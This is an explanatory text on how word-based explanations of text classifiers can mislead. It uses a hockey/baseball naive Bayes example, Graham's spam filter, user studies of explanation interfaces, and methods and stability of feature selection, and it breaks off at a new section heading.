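Suppose the explanation of the hockey message shows only "stanley", "ice" and the prior. A reader who added up their contributions would get odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 97 per cent. The classifier actually gave 76 per cent, because "pitch" and "season" together contributed −2.42. The numbers on the short list are correct, but leaving out the others makes the classifier look much more certain than it was. Sorting by absolute size helps somewhat, since the three largest contributions, from "stanley", "pitch" and "ice", give 88 per cent when combined with the prior.

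A program can make the sum exact again by adding one line, "all other words: −2.42". This line shows how strongly the missing words together favour baseball, without listing them. It is most useful for long texts. A message might contain fifty words that each contribute −0.1. None would appear in a list of the top ten, but together they would contribute −5, more than enough to outweigh "stanley" and "ice".

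Readers may also assume that a word missing from the list had no effect. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, warn that people infer incorrect information that an explanation never stated. They propose pairing explanations to prevent this. For example, a list of reasons for hockey could appear beside a list of reasons for baseball.

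### A spam filter that used only fifteen words

Another way to make a short list complete is to restrict the calculation to the words on the list. The programmer Paul Graham did this for a different reason, to catch more spam. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes a filter trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. It gave each word a probability that an email containing it was spam. For each new message, it picked the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and ignored the rest. If p₁ to p₁₅ are the probabilities for those words, the score was:

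P(spam) = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

This is a form of naive Bayes in which each word adds log(p / (1 − p)) to the log-odds, with no term for the prior. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) explains that he treated spam and ordinary mail as equally likely because the proportion of spam in his mail varied too much from hour to hour to be useful. The score therefore depends only on the fifteen words' probabilities, and a reader could check it with a calculator.

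In one message that Graham prints, "madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a spam probability of 0.99. Eight of the fifteen words the filter used pointed towards ordinary mail, including "shortest" and "mandatory" at about 0.05. The score came to 0.9027, just over the filter's threshold of 0.9. If the filter had used only fourteen words, it would have left out "valuable", at 0.82, and the message would have scored 0.67 and reached the inbox. The list of fifteen words explains the score completely, but it doesn't show that the outcome depended on using fifteen.

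The hockey classifier could also use only the three strongest words in each message. It would then give the example message an 88 per cent probability of being about hockey. "Stanley", "pitch", "ice" and the prior would fully explain that prediction, whereas they only partly explain the original classifier's. EluciDebug also restricts its model to a few words, but it uses the same ten for every message, while Graham's filter chose a new set each time.

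Graham gives two reasons for ignoring the other words. A filter that counted them all would tend to miss long spam messages that tell a life story before the sales pitch, and spammers could evade it by adding random text. Graham notes in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that padding a message with neutral words such as "onion" has no effect when the filter counts only fifteen words.

In 2002, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages in his own mail and blocked no legitimate ones. An earlier filter by Pantel and Lin, which used every word, caught 92 per cent of spam. However, it was trained on only 626 messages and it ignored the email headers, which Graham considered the most important difference between the filters, so the comparison doesn't show how much the limit of fifteen words helped.

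A fixed limit can also make the choice of words arbitrary when they tie. In another of Graham's examples, more than fifteen words had the maximum probability of 0.99, and the filter used the first fifteen it found. "Dalco", which had occurred three times in his spam, tied with "optmails", which had occurred 1,223 times in web addresses. He later gave slightly higher probabilities to words that had occurred more than ten times in spam and never in ordinary mail, so that they would come first. He also considered replacing the fixed limit with a threshold and using every word above it, but warned that the threshold would have to be very high, or spammers could fill their messages with innocent words.

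### Showing the rest on request

Most classifiers use more words than a short list can hold. A display can show the most influential words first and let the reader open the full list, which designers call progressive disclosure. Kulesza and colleagues took this approach in AutoCoder, their 2010 program for labelling research transcripts. AutoCoder lists features beside each predicted label in order of influence.

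Each entry is a sentence instead of a number. In one, the absence of a question mark "often means" that a segment belongs under "Info Gained", the label for passages in which someone learns something. The researchers based the wording on an earlier study in which nine students corrected labels on paper printouts. After reading explanations, several students realised that the program used probabilities but still expected it to follow fixed rules. The researchers included "often" to discourage this expectation. Before seeing any explanations, none of the nine thought that a missing word or punctuation mark could count as evidence, so AutoCoder lists absent features too.

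The display also shows how many segments contain each feature, and selecting an entry highlights those segments. Someone considering deleting a feature needs to know whether it is decisive for one segment and occurs almost nowhere else, or has a small effect on hundreds. A computer icon marks the program's own reasons, and a person icon marks reasons the user has added.

The email prototype that Kulesza and colleagues described in 2011 was meant to show everything. It drew a bar for each word, and the user could drag a bar up or down to change how much the word mattered to a folder, so a weight left off the screen could not be corrected. The designers regarded these bars as the program's source code, since nobody could read its logic in any other form. They therefore rejected versions of the chart that omitted details, according to a passage reproduced by Stumpf.

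Showing every feature has a drawback too, because the word that needs correcting may be hard to find among hundreds of others. AutoCoder compromises with an expandable list that shows the strongest features first. Users can expand it to correct any of the others, but they may never do so.

### Experiments on length and staging

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) tested how much detail helps people understand a music recommender. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight songs the program had chosen for them. They received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it. The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones.

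The program chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees. Less sound ones showed one tree that approximated all 100, and the least sound showed a rule about one property of the song, such as how danceable it was. The most complete explanations also gave the program's confidence in its choice, a flow chart of the whole process and all fifteen listeners whose tastes had guided the recommendations. The least complete left out the confidence and the flow chart and showed only five of the listeners.

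People whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete got three of the four highest scores. Most people in the medium group scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected a medium amount of detail to work best. Only people with the fullest explanations correctly described how the program selected songs. Overall, completeness mattered more than soundness, and it also made people more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort of reading. Very simplified explanations were more mentally demanding and lost people's trust.

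With 17 people in four groups, these results are suggestive at best. They are also weak evidence of how long a list of words should be, because the fuller explanations added new kinds of information, such as the flow chart, and not just more items of the same kind. Adding a seventh or eighth word might help much less. Participants also had a reason to study the explanations, because the researcher kept asking them questions. Ordinary users may have no such reason. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier work by Bunt and colleagues, who found that people with no direct control over a system's reasoning had very little interest in explanations.

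Other research gives some support for showing people less at first. In one experiment, people compared a system that gave overall feedback with a more transparent one that gave feedback in increments. They expected the more transparent system to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the constant feedback was distracting and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about how the system worked. A second study suggested that people may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even if it hides possible errors, because it helps them form a working idea of the system. Simplified feedback is a reasonable way to introduce a system, but a poor choice when people need to find its errors.

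Luss and Dhurandhar tested their series of shrinking explanations on 37 people with quantitative backgrounds. Participants saw a handwritten digit that two models had classified differently, along with an explanation from each model, and had to say which model had made which prediction. They answered correctly 59 per cent of the time with the series, 41 per cent with a single minimal explanation and 44 per cent with LIME. Seeing how an explanation changes as it shrinks seems to have helped. The study used images, partly because reading texts would have made it too laborious, so the benefit may not carry over to lists of words.

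The largest of these experiments did use text. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked 480 people to estimate what percentage of other people would call a comment toxic. Each person judged 48 comments from Wikipedia discussions, choosing one of four ranges, such as 50 to 75 per cent. Four groups of 80 saw a model's prediction for each comment. Three of these groups also saw highlighting on all the passages the model classified as toxic, on only the most telling passage, or on individual toxic words.

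| Shown with the prediction | Correct | Toxicity underestimated | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 52.5% | 31.5% | 11.9 |
| All toxic passages | 52.4% | 33.7% | 10.0 |
| One passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Individual words | 51.8% | 34.6% | 9.9 |

Neither the presence nor the amount of highlighting made a significant difference to accuracy. Highlighting all the toxic passages saved about two seconds per comment compared with showing the prediction alone. When people saw no prediction, it also raised the share of judgments that underestimated toxicity from 28 to 35 per cent and lowered the share that overestimated it from 18 to 13 per cent. The researchers think people concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. A short list of words could have the same effect on a reader who checks only those words.

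The test was not very sensitive to the length of the explanation. The model classified about half of the comments as non-toxic and highlighted little or nothing in them, so the three versions looked much the same for those comments. The highlighting also had no ranking and never marked evidence that a comment was harmless. The individual words came from a separate logistic regression model, so they did not explain the prediction that people saw next to them. People did about as well with these words as with the real explanations, so we can't use their accuracy to measure how much any version taught them about the model.

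## How a learning algorithm selects its own features

To choose features for a classifier that works on word counts, a program splits the training texts into words, drops those that are too common or too rare, scores the rest and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Some learning algorithms discard more words during training. Neural networks form their own features inside the network. Nobody has to check whether a reader would accept a word as a reason for a prediction.

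### From raw text to a vocabulary

The program first splits each text at spaces and punctuation marks, and usually changes capitals to lower case. This step limits what an explanation can contain. For example, "Stanley Cup" becomes two features, "stanley" and "cup", unless the program also counts pairs of words. Many programs then apply stemming, which merges different forms of a word into one feature, so that "skates" and "skating" share a count. The shared form is not always a word. Porter's original stemming algorithm turns "hockey" into "hockei", which is how it would appear in an unedited explanation.

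The features can be fragments of text instead of words. Jurafsky and Martin describe langid.py, a naive Bayes program that identifies the language of a text. It starts with every sequence of one to four bytes in its training texts and keeps the 7,000 most informative. A list of its strongest features would consist of fragments such as "nya".

Next, the program may remove stop words, very common words such as "the" and "a". It can treat the 10 to 100 most frequent words in the training texts as stop words, or use a ready-made list. Jurafsky and Martin note that removing stop words seldom improves accuracy, so most systems keep the whole vocabulary. Removal can also discard useful words. *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification* (Forman, 2003) gives the example of "can", which helps to separate texts about recycling aluminium from texts about recycling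 glass.

Removing rare words has a much larger effect. One of Forman's collections consists of 1,800 abstracts of computer science papers, with about 12,500 different words. Dropping every word that occurred fewer than three times removed 7,333 words, or almost 60 per cent, while dropping every word that occurred in more than a quarter of the abstracts would remove only 28. The usual justification for removing rare words is that they are unlikely to appear in future texts, and that two occurrences provide little evidence about a class. But the rule also removes new names, such as that of a player who has just joined a team, and no explanation can mention them until the program learns from more messages.

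### Scoring the words

The program then gives each remaining word a score for how well it separates the classes, and keeps the highest-scoring words. The most common score is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the class. For a group of messages in which a fraction p are about hockey and the rest about baseball, the uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

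The entropy is 1 bit when the group is evenly split and 0 when every message belongs to the same class. Information gain compares the entropy before and after dividing the messages into those that contain the word w and those that don't:

information gain = H(all messages) − [P(w) × H(messages with w) + P(no w) × H(messages without w)]

Suppose the training set has five hockey messages and five baseball messages, and "playoffs" occurs in three of the hockey messages and none of the baseball messages. The entropy of the whole set is 1 bit. The three messages with "playoffs" are all about hockey, so their entropy is 0. The other seven are two hockey and five baseball messages, so their entropy is 0.863 bits. The information gain is 1 − (0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.863), or about 0.40 bits.

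Chi-square, the main alternative, compares the number of messages in each group with the number expected if the word and class were unrelated. The score is the sum of (O − E)² / E over all four combinations of word and class, where O is the observed count and E is the expected count. For example, a word that occurs in three of ten messages would be expected in 1.5 messages from each folder. The score for "playoffs" is 4.29.

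Stanford NLP, an online version of a 2008 textbook, traces early uses of these two measures for selecting words to 1994 and 1995. It calls information gain "mutual information", a name other authors use for a different score.

### Words selected by luck

In a training set of ten messages, even a meaningless word can easily reach a gain of 0.40 bits. Suppose a word has nothing to do with either sport and appears in three of the ten messages at random. Of the 120 ways to choose three messages out of ten, ten take all three from the hockey folder and another ten take all three from the baseball folder. The word therefore has a one-in-six chance of appearing in only one class, which would give it the same gain as "playoffs".

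The last column of this table gives the probability that a word placed at random in the same number of messages would be split at least as unevenly between the two folders.

| Hockey messages with the word | Baseball messages with the word | Information gain (bits) | Chi-square | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 | 6.67 | 5% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 4.29 | 17% |
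| 4 | 1 | 0.28 | 3.60 | 21% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 2.50 | 44% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 100% |

If the messages contain 60 meaningless words that each occur in three of them, then on average ten of these words will score 0.40. That is enough to fill the ten-word vocabulary that Kulesza and colleagues gave EluciDebug, which started from a training set of this size. A real hockey word such as "ice" would score only 0.28 if it occurred in four hockey messages and one baseball message, so it could be left out of the vocabulary.

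The problem is worse in real messages because words do not occur independently. If one person wrote three of the five hockey messages and signed each with the same job title and address, every word of the signature would score 0.40. With add-one smoothing and equally long folders, each would also get the same weight as "zamboni", about +1.39, so the sender's street could appear near the top of an explanation.

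The chi-square test is meant to guard against luck, but it relies on an approximation that fails when expected counts are small, and Forman warns that this makes it behave erratically. A single word is supposed to score above 3.84 by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. "Playoffs" scores 4.29, but the true probability of a score at least that high arising by chance is 17 per cent. Cambridge University Press's *Assessing chi-square as a feature selection method* (2008), a page from the same textbook, says the test needs a standard adjustment, the Yates correction. This correction lowers the score of "playoffs" to 1.90, well below the threshold.

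Even an accurate test would let some meaningless words through, because the program tests so many. At the 5 per cent level, about 50 out of 1,000 unrelated words would pass. According to the textbook, this is mostly harmless, since a few extra words rarely affect classification and the program only needs a ranking. That is reasonable if accuracy is the only goal, but less reassuring for explanations, where a reader sees the words one at a time and may mistake one that passed by chance for a reason.

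With more training data, a meaningless word is much less likely to score well by chance. Suppose there are 50 messages in each folder and "playoffs" occurs in 30 hockey messages and no baseball messages. Its information gain is still 0.40 bits, but the chance that a meaningless word would match it is about 3 in a trillion. Rare words remain a problem, because a meaningless word that occurs in three of the hundred messages still appears in only one class about a quarter of the time. However, it then scores only 0.03 bits, so it is selected only if the program keeps a long list. Stanford NLP's *Feature selection* gives the example of "arachnocentric", a rare word that happens to occur only in training documents about China. A classifier that keeps it may assign any later document about spiders to China.

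Information gain alone doesn't show how far we can trust a score. Stanford NLP's *Mutual information* gives the example of the word "export" in 801,948 news articles, of which 190 are about poultry. "Export" occurs in 26 per cent of the poultry articles and 3 per cent of the others. Its information gain is only 0.00011 bits, mostly because so few articles are about poultry that there is little uncertainty to remove. But Stanford NLP's *Chi-square feature selection* calculates a chi-square score of 284 for the word, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. The gain in the hockey example is more than 3,000 times as large, yet it could easily be due to chance.

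### Comparisons of selection methods

In the classic comparison, *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization*, Yang and Pedersen (1997) tested five measures and found information gain and chi-square the most effective. On a collection of Reuters news stories, they could remove up to 98 per cent of the distinct words and still improve the accuracy of a classifier that labels each text by its most similar training texts. Keeping the words that occur in the most documents worked about as well, and the scores from the three methods were strongly correlated. The measure they called mutual information did poorly because it favours rare words, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

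Six years later, Forman ran a much larger study, comparing twelve measures on 229 two-class problems and selecting between 10 and 2,000 words for a linear support vector machine. On average, only two measures produced a better F1 score than the full vocabulary. Information gain was slightly better, and a new measure, bi-normal separation, did best with 500 to 1,000 words. For each class, bi-normal separation converts the proportion of documents containing the word to a position on the normal curve, then takes the distance between the two positions. With only 20 to 50 words, information gain was better.

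Bi-normal separation also keeps more words that count against a class than the other measure does. Forman found such words useful when searching for his own home page, because "boxer" and "champion" ruled out pages about George Foreman. In his experiments, favouring words that count against a class helped the classifier find more of the class's documents, and favouring words that support the class made its labels more precise. The choice of measure therefore affects how much opposing evidence an explanation can show.

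Naive Bayes gains more from selection than a support vector machine does. Stanford NLP reports that, on a news collection with 132,776 different words, selecting words by information gain raised the F1 score of multinomial naive Bayes by about 0.1, with the best result at 100 words. The Bernoulli version gained more than 0.2 and did best with ten. A short vocabulary can therefore make naive Bayes both more accurate and easier to explain, whereas the main reasons to use a very short one with a support vector machine are to reduce computation and improve readability.

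### Penalties that remove words during training

Logistic regression can select words while it learns their weights. The best-known way of doing this is the lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996. Instead of minimising only the errors on the training texts, the lasso adds a charge for using weights at all, and minimises:

training error + λ × (|weight₁| + |weight₂| + |weight₃| + …)

The vertical bars mean that a weight's sign doesn't matter. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is large, most weights end up at exactly zero, and those words drop out of the model.

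Weights reach zero because the penalty is proportional to their size. Raising a word's weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the penalty, so the word stays out of the model unless it reduces the training error by more than that. If the penalty used the square of each weight, the same step would add only 0.0001λ. Giving almost any word a small weight would then reduce the error by more than it added to the penalty, so the model would keep nearly every word.

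The lasso selects words by what each adds to the other words in the model, whereas information gain scores every word separately. When there are more features than training examples, as is usual with text, the lasso selects at most as many features as there are examples, according to *ElasticNet*, Zou's slides on the method's successor. With ten training messages, it could keep no more than ten words, even if thirty were informative.

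### Correlated words

Words that tend to occur together cause different problems for different methods. In the earlier example, the odds of hockey were 3.2 to 1, and "stanley" had multiplied them by 8. Suppose "cup" always accompanies "stanley" and has the same ratio. Adding it to the vocabulary multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 25.6 to 1, and the probability of hockey rises from 76 to 96 per cent, even though "cup" adds no new evidence once "stanley" has been seen. Rennie, Shih and colleagues observe in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* that naive Bayes's severe assumptions make it fast but also worsen its results, and they propose simple corrections.

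Scoring words by information gain does not prevent this. "Stanley" and "cup" would get the same score, so both would enter the vocabulary unless they tied for its last place. In a ten-word vocabulary, the pair would take up two places with the same information.

The lasso removes the double counting, but its choice between the two words becomes arbitrary. If the words always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the same training error and the same penalty of 2λ, so the result depends on details of the software, such as which word it processes first. If the words occur together often but not always, a handful of training messages can determine which one the lasso selects.

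*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proposes a fix for this tendency to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The elastic net adds a second penalty, on the squares of the weights. The squares of 2 and 0 add up to 4, but the squares of 1 and 1 add up to 2, so the penalty is smaller when correlated words share the weight. Strongly correlated words then tend to enter or leave the model together.

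If the pair is worth 2.08 in total, a lasso explanation might list "stanley" at +2.08 and omit "cup". An elastic net explanation would list each at about +1.04, and naive Bayes would list each at +2.08. Each list would be accurate for its own model, but a reader of the naive Bayes list would probably see two strong, separate reasons for hockey, while a reader of the lasso list might conclude that "cup" was irrelevant.

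### How much the selected features change

Luck and correlation both make the selected features depend on the particular texts in the training set. To measure this, researchers alter the training data slightly, select features again and compare the lists. Most use bootstrap samples, made by drawing examples at random from the original data and putting each one back before the next draw. A bootstrap sample is usually as large as the original data but contains only about 63 per cent of its examples, some more than once.

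*Quantitative Analysis of Narrative Reports of Psychedelic Drugs* (2012) applied this test to real text. The task was to tell from a written account which of ten drugs the writer had taken. A selection procedure based on random forests reduced the vocabulary to 110 words. The researchers then repeated the procedure on 200 bootstrap samples, and it selected the median word in 77 per cent of them. It selected a quarter of the words in at least 98 per cent of the samples, but another quarter in 53 per cent or less, so a sizeable part of the list could easily have been different.

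Most recent measurements come from data other than text. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) predicted opioid use disorder from the diagnosis codes in patients' records. Like words in documents, the codes are numerous, but each patient has only a few. The study compared lists of the top 100 codes by Jaccard similarity, the number of codes in both lists divided by the number in either. The most stable method averaged 0.98. The elastic net averaged 0.69, so two of its lists typically shared about 82 codes. The study suggests that correlated codes were the likely cause, so sharing weight among related features evidently doesn't remove the problem.

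*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 15 selection methods on 71 datasets, with 25 bootstrap samples for each test of stability. Most methods were stable when there were many examples per feature and became increasingly unstable as that ratio fell. The comparison excluded text, but according to Forman, a text classifier often has more than ten times as many possible words as training documents. If the pattern also holds for text, most methods would be unstable when selecting words.

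In that benchmark, the most accurate methods, which use decision trees, were not the most stable. The F-test, a simple statistical test that scores one feature at a time, was the most stable and still among the better methods for accuracy. *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability* (2011) compared 32 methods on gene data and reported a similar result. The t-test, which ranks features in the same order as the F-test when there are two classes, was more accurate and more stable than a more elaborate method. Neither the elastic net nor a technique designed to stabilise the lasso was significantly more stable than the lasso. Simple scores may be more stable because they rate each feature separately, so correlated features don't compete for a place. "Stanley" and "cup" both stay on the list, which makes it more stable but more repetitive.

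Bootstrap tests probably make selection look steadier than it is, because the samples share so many examples. *Causal Inference, Biomarker Discovery, Graph Neural Network, Feature Selection* (2025) used a stricter test, dividing a set of lung cancer data into five parts with no patients in common and selecting the top 50 genes from each. Only one gene appeared in all five lists with an older method, compared with nine with the study's own method. The task was also harder because each part contained only a fifth of the data. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) cites an estimate that gene studies need at least thousands of samples for a stable selection, though they typically have hundreds.

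#### Attempts to stabilise the selection

Stability selection addresses unstable feature choices by repeating the selection on many random samples and keeping the features picked often enough. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) uses a default threshold of 70 per cent, and cautions that the features it excludes may still be informative.

Scoring each word by how often the lasso selects it across samples can miss correlated words. If the lasso keeps "stanley" in half of the samples and "cup" in the other half, each word scores 50 per cent and both fall below a threshold set higher than that, even though the lasso kept one of them every time. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) identifies this weakness and proposes measuring the stability of sets of features instead, so that near-equivalent features can substitute for each other.

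*Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) instead fits many models, restricting each to random subsets of the features, and averages the results. Smaller subsets gave larger gains in stability, both in the mathematical guarantee and in experiments. However, the averaged model can use any word that at least one of its members selected, so its explanation may need a longer word list.

A stable selection can also be consistently bad. Two of the 32 methods in the gene comparison were both more stable and less accurate than picking genes at random. No method can make up for missing data, either. *Random forest models of the retention constants in the thin layer chromatography* (2011) points out that if the training set has too few molecules of some type, the features that best describe them may rank too low for selection, whatever the algorithm.

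### Equally accurate models with different features

The chromatography study also found that the selected features could change a great deal while accuracy stayed fairly stable. The researchers predicted a chemical property of molecules from their structure and repeated the selection on different samples. Only 5 features appeared in at least 90 per cent of the repetitions, and only 23 in at least half. In the psychedelic drug study, discarding most of the words made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 46.2 per cent with the 110 selected words and 45.5 per cent with the full vocabulary.

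A poor selection of features reduces accuracy. In SelectArena, with the strongest of the five prediction models, the improvement over randomly chosen features varied by 15.8 percentage points across selection methods. But when many features carry overlapping information, many selections can be good, and accuracy gives little reason to prefer one of them.

Suppose two hockey classifiers are identical except that the first kept "stanley" and the second kept "cup", each with a weight of 2.08. As long as the words always occur together, the classifiers give every message the same probability. For a message containing both words, the first classifier's explanation lists "stanley" and the second's lists "cup", and both explanations are correct. But if a message mentions drinking a cup of coffee at a baseball game, only the second classifier multiplies the odds of hockey by 8. If no test message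 contains one word without the other, the two classifiers will have identical test scores.

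## What an explanation in machine-selected features leaves out

Both of those classifiers, the one that kept "stanley" and the one that kept "cup", give a reason that a hockey fan would accept. Training does nothing to guarantee this. The argument for expecting worse goes as follows:

1. An exact list of contributions contains only features that the model uses.
2. The model uses features because they helped to predict the labels of its training texts.
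3. A feature can help with prediction without being a reason for the label, and a person's reason may not correspond to any feature.

If this is right, the list of most influential features may omit the reason a person would give, and a word near the top may not be a reason at all.

The claim about what models use is only roughly true, because a naive Bayes classifier with a full vocabulary keeps every word, including unhelpful ones, and a selection procedure picks some words by chance. The other two claims need evidence about what people count as reasons and what classifiers rely on.

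### Reasons that the model can't represent

Kulesza and colleagues collected people's own reasons in the paper-based study that preceded AutoCoder. The nine participants studied psychology or human-computer interaction and had no experience of machine learning. They read transcripts of people looking for errors in spreadsheets. Each transcript segment had one of four labels: "Seeking Information", "Information Gained", "Information Lost" or "None". The researchers told participants that a computer had assigned the labels, but a researcher had assigned them by hand, and the team had then changed 30 per cent at random so that there would be mistakes to correct.

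For the first half hour, participants corrected the labels and explained how the program should have decided. The researchers counted the types of information the participants mentioned.

| Type of information | Mentions |
|---|---|
| A segment as a whole | 157 |
| Several words together | 98 |
| Relationships between words or segments | 44 |
| A single word | 41 |
| Ruling out the other labels | 34 |
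| Punctuation | 12 |
| Probabilities | 4 |

A bag-of-words classifier has features for single words, and for punctuation if the program keeps it. These two types account for 53 of the 390 mentions (14 per cent). One participant said the phrase "Why does" was key to recognising that someone was seeking information. The classifier would split it into "why" and "does", and a program that removes stop words might discard both.

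Another participant chose "None" because the segment fitted none of the other labels. A probabilistic classifier compares all the labels, so it too may assign "None" because the others fit badly. But it has no feature for this comparison, so a list of its features would show only the words.

The participants did not expect the program to reason as they did. Almost all thought it looked for single keywords. Only two mentioned several words together, and only one mentioned relationships. After they spent 20 minutes with transcripts that included explanations, seven thought the order of words or segments mattered, and five mentioned combinations of words. The explanations illustrated ten types of feature and relationship that a learning algorithm could use. Neither the explanations nor the labels came from a working classifier.

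The counts show what people say but not what would make a program more accurate. With nine participants, one talkative person could also account for many of the mentions. The largest category is also the hardest to turn into a feature, because someone who says that a whole remark shows confusion has understood the remark without identifying anything in it that a program could count.

Word combinations are easier to add, but there are too many. A vocabulary of 2,000 words allows 4 million ordered pairs. Most pairs that occur would do so only once or twice, too rarely to distinguish a useful pair from one that seems useful by chance. Kulesza and colleagues note that using every combination would fill the model with irrelevant features, and that a designer can't predict which ones each user will need.

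Sometimes the reason for an answer isn't in the text, so no choice of highlighted words can express it. Teaching slides from the University of Washington give the example of a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The answer is "air" because people throw frisbees to each other outdoors, but the question doesn't mention this.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains any text classifier's predictions in words, even if the classifier's features are not words. LIME removes words from the text at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a short list of weighted words to the results. The list can therefore include a word for which the model has no separate feature. However, LIME is still limited to its own vocabulary, which for images consists of patches of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that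 it couldn't explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone does not belong to any particular patch.

A reason missing from the model may be a good predictor that was never among the features available to it. *Flock* describes a system that asks online workers to compare pairs of examples and suggest features that distinguish them. On six tasks, including detecting deception and telling impressionist painters apart, these features did more than 10 per cent better than standard machine-extracted ones. Combining both types could do better than either alone, so each contained information the other lacked.

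### Words that reveal where a text came from

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in the 20 Newsgroups collection. It classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly, but the explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which all come from the posts' headers.

"Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those posts are about atheism. With two classes of equal size, a naive Bayes classifier that recorded only the presence of words would treat "Posting" as strong evidence for atheism, giving it a contribution of +4.60, more than twice that of "stanley" in the hockey example. The word also occurs in the held-out posts, so using it improves the classifier's score on the usual test of accuracy.

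To test the classifier on other texts, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. Its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also trained a second classifier after manually removing many of the features that would not generalize.

| Classifier | Newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

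Anyone who chose by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would pick the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Even the cleaned classifier was almost 20 percentage points less accurate on the web pages than on the posts, so the headers were not the only problem, and the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

The problem also affects naive Bayes. In *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a naive Bayes classifier trained on four of the groups has an F1 score of 0.88 on complete test posts and 0.77 on the same posts without headers, signatures and quotations. Some of this drop may have a different cause, since removing quotations also removes words about the topic.

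The page also prints ten "most informative" words for each group, but it ranks them by how common they are within the group, so "edu" and "com" appear in all four lists. A newer example, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, uses a different linear classifier and ranks words by their average effect on its score. The top five for atheism are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". Keith posted from a Caltech address, and other people's replies quoted his name and address.

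After the program strips this material and retrains the classifier, the top five features become "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post". "Don" is presumably left over from "don't" after the program splits it at the apostrophe. The new classifier shows more realistically how well the method can recognise topics, but a reader would find most of these words no more convincing as reasons than "caltech".

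### Puzzling words that are good evidence

A word that looks strange in an explanation can reflect a real pattern in how people write. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines logistic regression classifiers that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. "Problems" can be evidence for a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" is evidence for a negative review of a car part, because customers expect a part to fit and seldom mention it unless it doesn't.

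These classifiers had no feature for the phrase that a person would give as the reason, as with "no fun" in the film review. Even "no" was probably missing, because the researchers had removed stop words. A feature for the phrase would fix the explanation for "problems", but not the one for "fit", where the reason is what customers bother to mention.

The same word can support opposite predictions for different products. "Minutes" counts towards a positive review of a car part that takes five minutes to install, but towards a negative review of a pet product that broke within minutes.

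Qu and colleagues trained five classifiers, one per product category, on 200,000 reviews each. All five had F1 scores of at least 0.90. They then looked for puzzling words among the 200 with the highest weights and the 200 with the lowest. The language model BART estimated which sentiment each word would suggest to a person. Its estimates for 600 words correlated at 0.91 with the judgments of the study's 300 participants.

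In the main task, each participant saw four puzzling words. For each, they judged whether it indicated a positive or negative review, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes, because the researchers had chosen only words whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate.

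Fifty people did this without help. They judged the sentiment correctly in 50 per cent of cases, and they both judged it correctly and accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25 per cent. Neither result is better than guessing. Five other groups of 50 saw information from the training reviews. The table shows where they did significantly better than the first group.

| Information shown | Sentiment correct | Sentiment correct and word accepted | Valid situations described |
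|---|---|---|---|
| Sample reviews containing the word | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common phrases containing the word | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart of positive and negative reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart by itself persuaded people that a word was good evidence but did not help them explain why. Qu and colleagues warn that figures alone may lead people to accept a model's behaviour without understanding it. A list of contributions is also a set of figures, so it carries the same risk.

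People may also invent a reason when they lack one. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and others, who highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as the basis for a prediction. Participants still came up with reasons why those words mattered.

The researchers deliberately selected puzzling words, so the study can't show how common such words are in ordinary explanations. Participants also judged each word in isolation, whereas someone reading the explanation of a single prediction would have the review in front of them and could see "no" before "problems".

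### Words that correct for other words

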